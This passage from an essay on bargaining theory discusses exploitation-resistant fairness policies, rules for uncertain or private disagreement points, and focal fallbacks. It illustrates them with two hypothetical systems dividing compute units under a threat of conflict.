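Before Yudkowsky proposed accepting unfair demands only some of the time, he described a related policy that doesn't use chance. Under this policy, from his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an agent accepts less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair. Suppose two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection would give them 8 each, and one agent thinks 12 each is fair. That agent should refuse an outcome that gives it 9 and the other agent 14, because accepting would reward the other agent for a skewed idea of fairness. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent, since the other agent would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

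A commenter proposed giving each party exactly what the other thinks it deserves. In the compute example, A gets 54 units, B gets 40, the remaining 26 go unused, and nobody fights. A's opinion affects only B's payoff, so A gains nothing by exaggerating its own fair share. Another commenter objected that a slightly spiteful agent would understate what the other deserves, since this would not reduce its own payoff. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making each move away from an agent's idea of fairness worse for both sides. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

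The version that uses chance does badly in the compute example. A thinks B deserves 40 units, and B gets 36 from war, so A can accept a demand for 66 only 13% of the time without rewarding it. A then averages 28 units. If A makes the demand instead, B can accept 80 about 54% of the time, but B averages only 38. Leaving 26 units idle is better than either outcome if the systems can commit to it. If they expect to divide the idle units later, they again have a reason to exaggerate.

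Neither version requires A and B to agree on what is fair, so both are more promising for them than meta-bargaining or rounds. But the probabilistic version requires an accurate forecast of what happens after a refusal. If A wrongly believed that both would keep their holdings after failed talks, it would think it could safely accept B's demand 27% of the time. B would then average 44 units, more than the 40 A considers fair, and so would gain from making the demand.

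### When the fallback is uncertain, random or secret

The parties might instead admit that they don't know what would follow a breakdown. *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) studies rules for this case. One of the main conditions on such rules, disagreement point concavity, requires that the parties do at least as well by settling now, based on the average fallback, as by waiting to find out which fallback is real (Bossert and Peters, 1999, *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*). *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses axioms about this uncertainty to derive a family of rules that includes the Nash solution.

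If A and B think that holdings and war are equally likely after failed talks, the average fallback is (47, 33) and the deal is 67 and 53. Waiting would give them 80 and 40 or 54 and 66, which also averages 67 and 53. But they have to share the probabilities. Let p be the chance that A gives to both keeping their holdings, and q the chance that B gives to it. Their demands then total

120 + 26(p − q)

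so there is a clash whenever A thinks its preferred fallback even slightly more likely than B does.

Bossert and Peters use a model without probabilities. The parties know only that the fallback is one of two points, and each party judges a rule by the smaller of the two gains it could receive. Splitting the surplus equally is efficient by their test and gives A and B 10 units each over the holdings fallback or 30 each over the conflict fallback. But the rule gives a different deal for each fallback, so A and B can't use it until they know which one applies.

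*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) replaces the disputed fallback with a lottery over who chooses the deal, like the coin toss behind Diffractor's random-dictator point. The winner can't withhold anything it could give the other party without making itself worse off. No party should accept less than its average payoff from the lottery, so the parties discard deals that give any of them less and imagine a new lottery over the rest. In the tariff example, the first round leaves tariffs between 0.25 and 0.5, the second leaves 0.364 to 0.375, and further rounds close in on 0.37. In the compute example, a single round gives each party 60 units.

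This needs no agreement about holdings or the odds of war, but both systems must believe that the draw would be binding.

Parties may also keep their fallbacks secret. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2022) consider two people who must agree which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and who get 25 cents each if they can't. Each privately knows how much they dislike risk, but everyone knows that both prefer a coin toss to failure. A symmetric rule that always reaches agreement has to use the coin toss, whatever their attitudes to risk. More generally, when the possible deals lie on a straight line, a rule that always reaches agreement can't make either party's expected payoff depend on the secret fallbacks. The proof assumes that the parties share prior beliefs that rule out no combination of fallbacks. Van Damme and Lang report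 a similar result for transferable payoffs in their 2025 version.

Suppose A and B are dividing 120 units. Without a deal, A would have 40 units and B would have either 20 or 40, which only B knows. The Nash solution gives B 50 units if its fallback is 20 and 60 if it is 40, so a weak B, with a fallback of 20, would claim to be strong. To remove this incentive to lie, talks have to fail at least a quarter of the time after B claims 40. At that rate, a weak B averages 50 units by lying, the same as it gets by being honest, while a strong B averages 55. If A and B want to be certain of a deal, they have to ignore each other's unverified claims, for example by fixing the split at 60 each.

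### Whether the most visible fallback wins

Koons argued that choosing a standard is a coordination problem. If so, it should help that current holdings are easier to see than the odds of a war, but in the compute example this advantage is too small to settle the choice. If B insists on the conflict fallback, it gains 26 units if A accepts and loses only 4 if A refuses. B will therefore start from holdings only if it is at least 87% sure that A will too.

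If A's defences instead cut B's chance of winning to 0.4, B does better to leave A alone after failed talks. A would then keep its 70 units, more than the 66 it would get from a deal based on conflict, so it demands 80 whatever it expects B to do. B can work this out, and it accepts 40 because it would have only 30 without a deal. Holdings serve as the fallback here because they are what the parties would really have without a deal, though being easy to see may also help.

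Two systems can make incompatible demands even if both start from holdings. Suppose A counts the 70 units it controls, B counts the 40 units it has title to, and each demands 10 more than it counts. Their demands of 80 and 50 exceed the 120 units available by 10. Dividing the units equally is simpler because it doesn't require working out who controls each unit or how they acquired it, and both systems prefer 60 units to war. But A already controls 70, so it has a reason to accept 60 only if it believes that refusing would lead to war.
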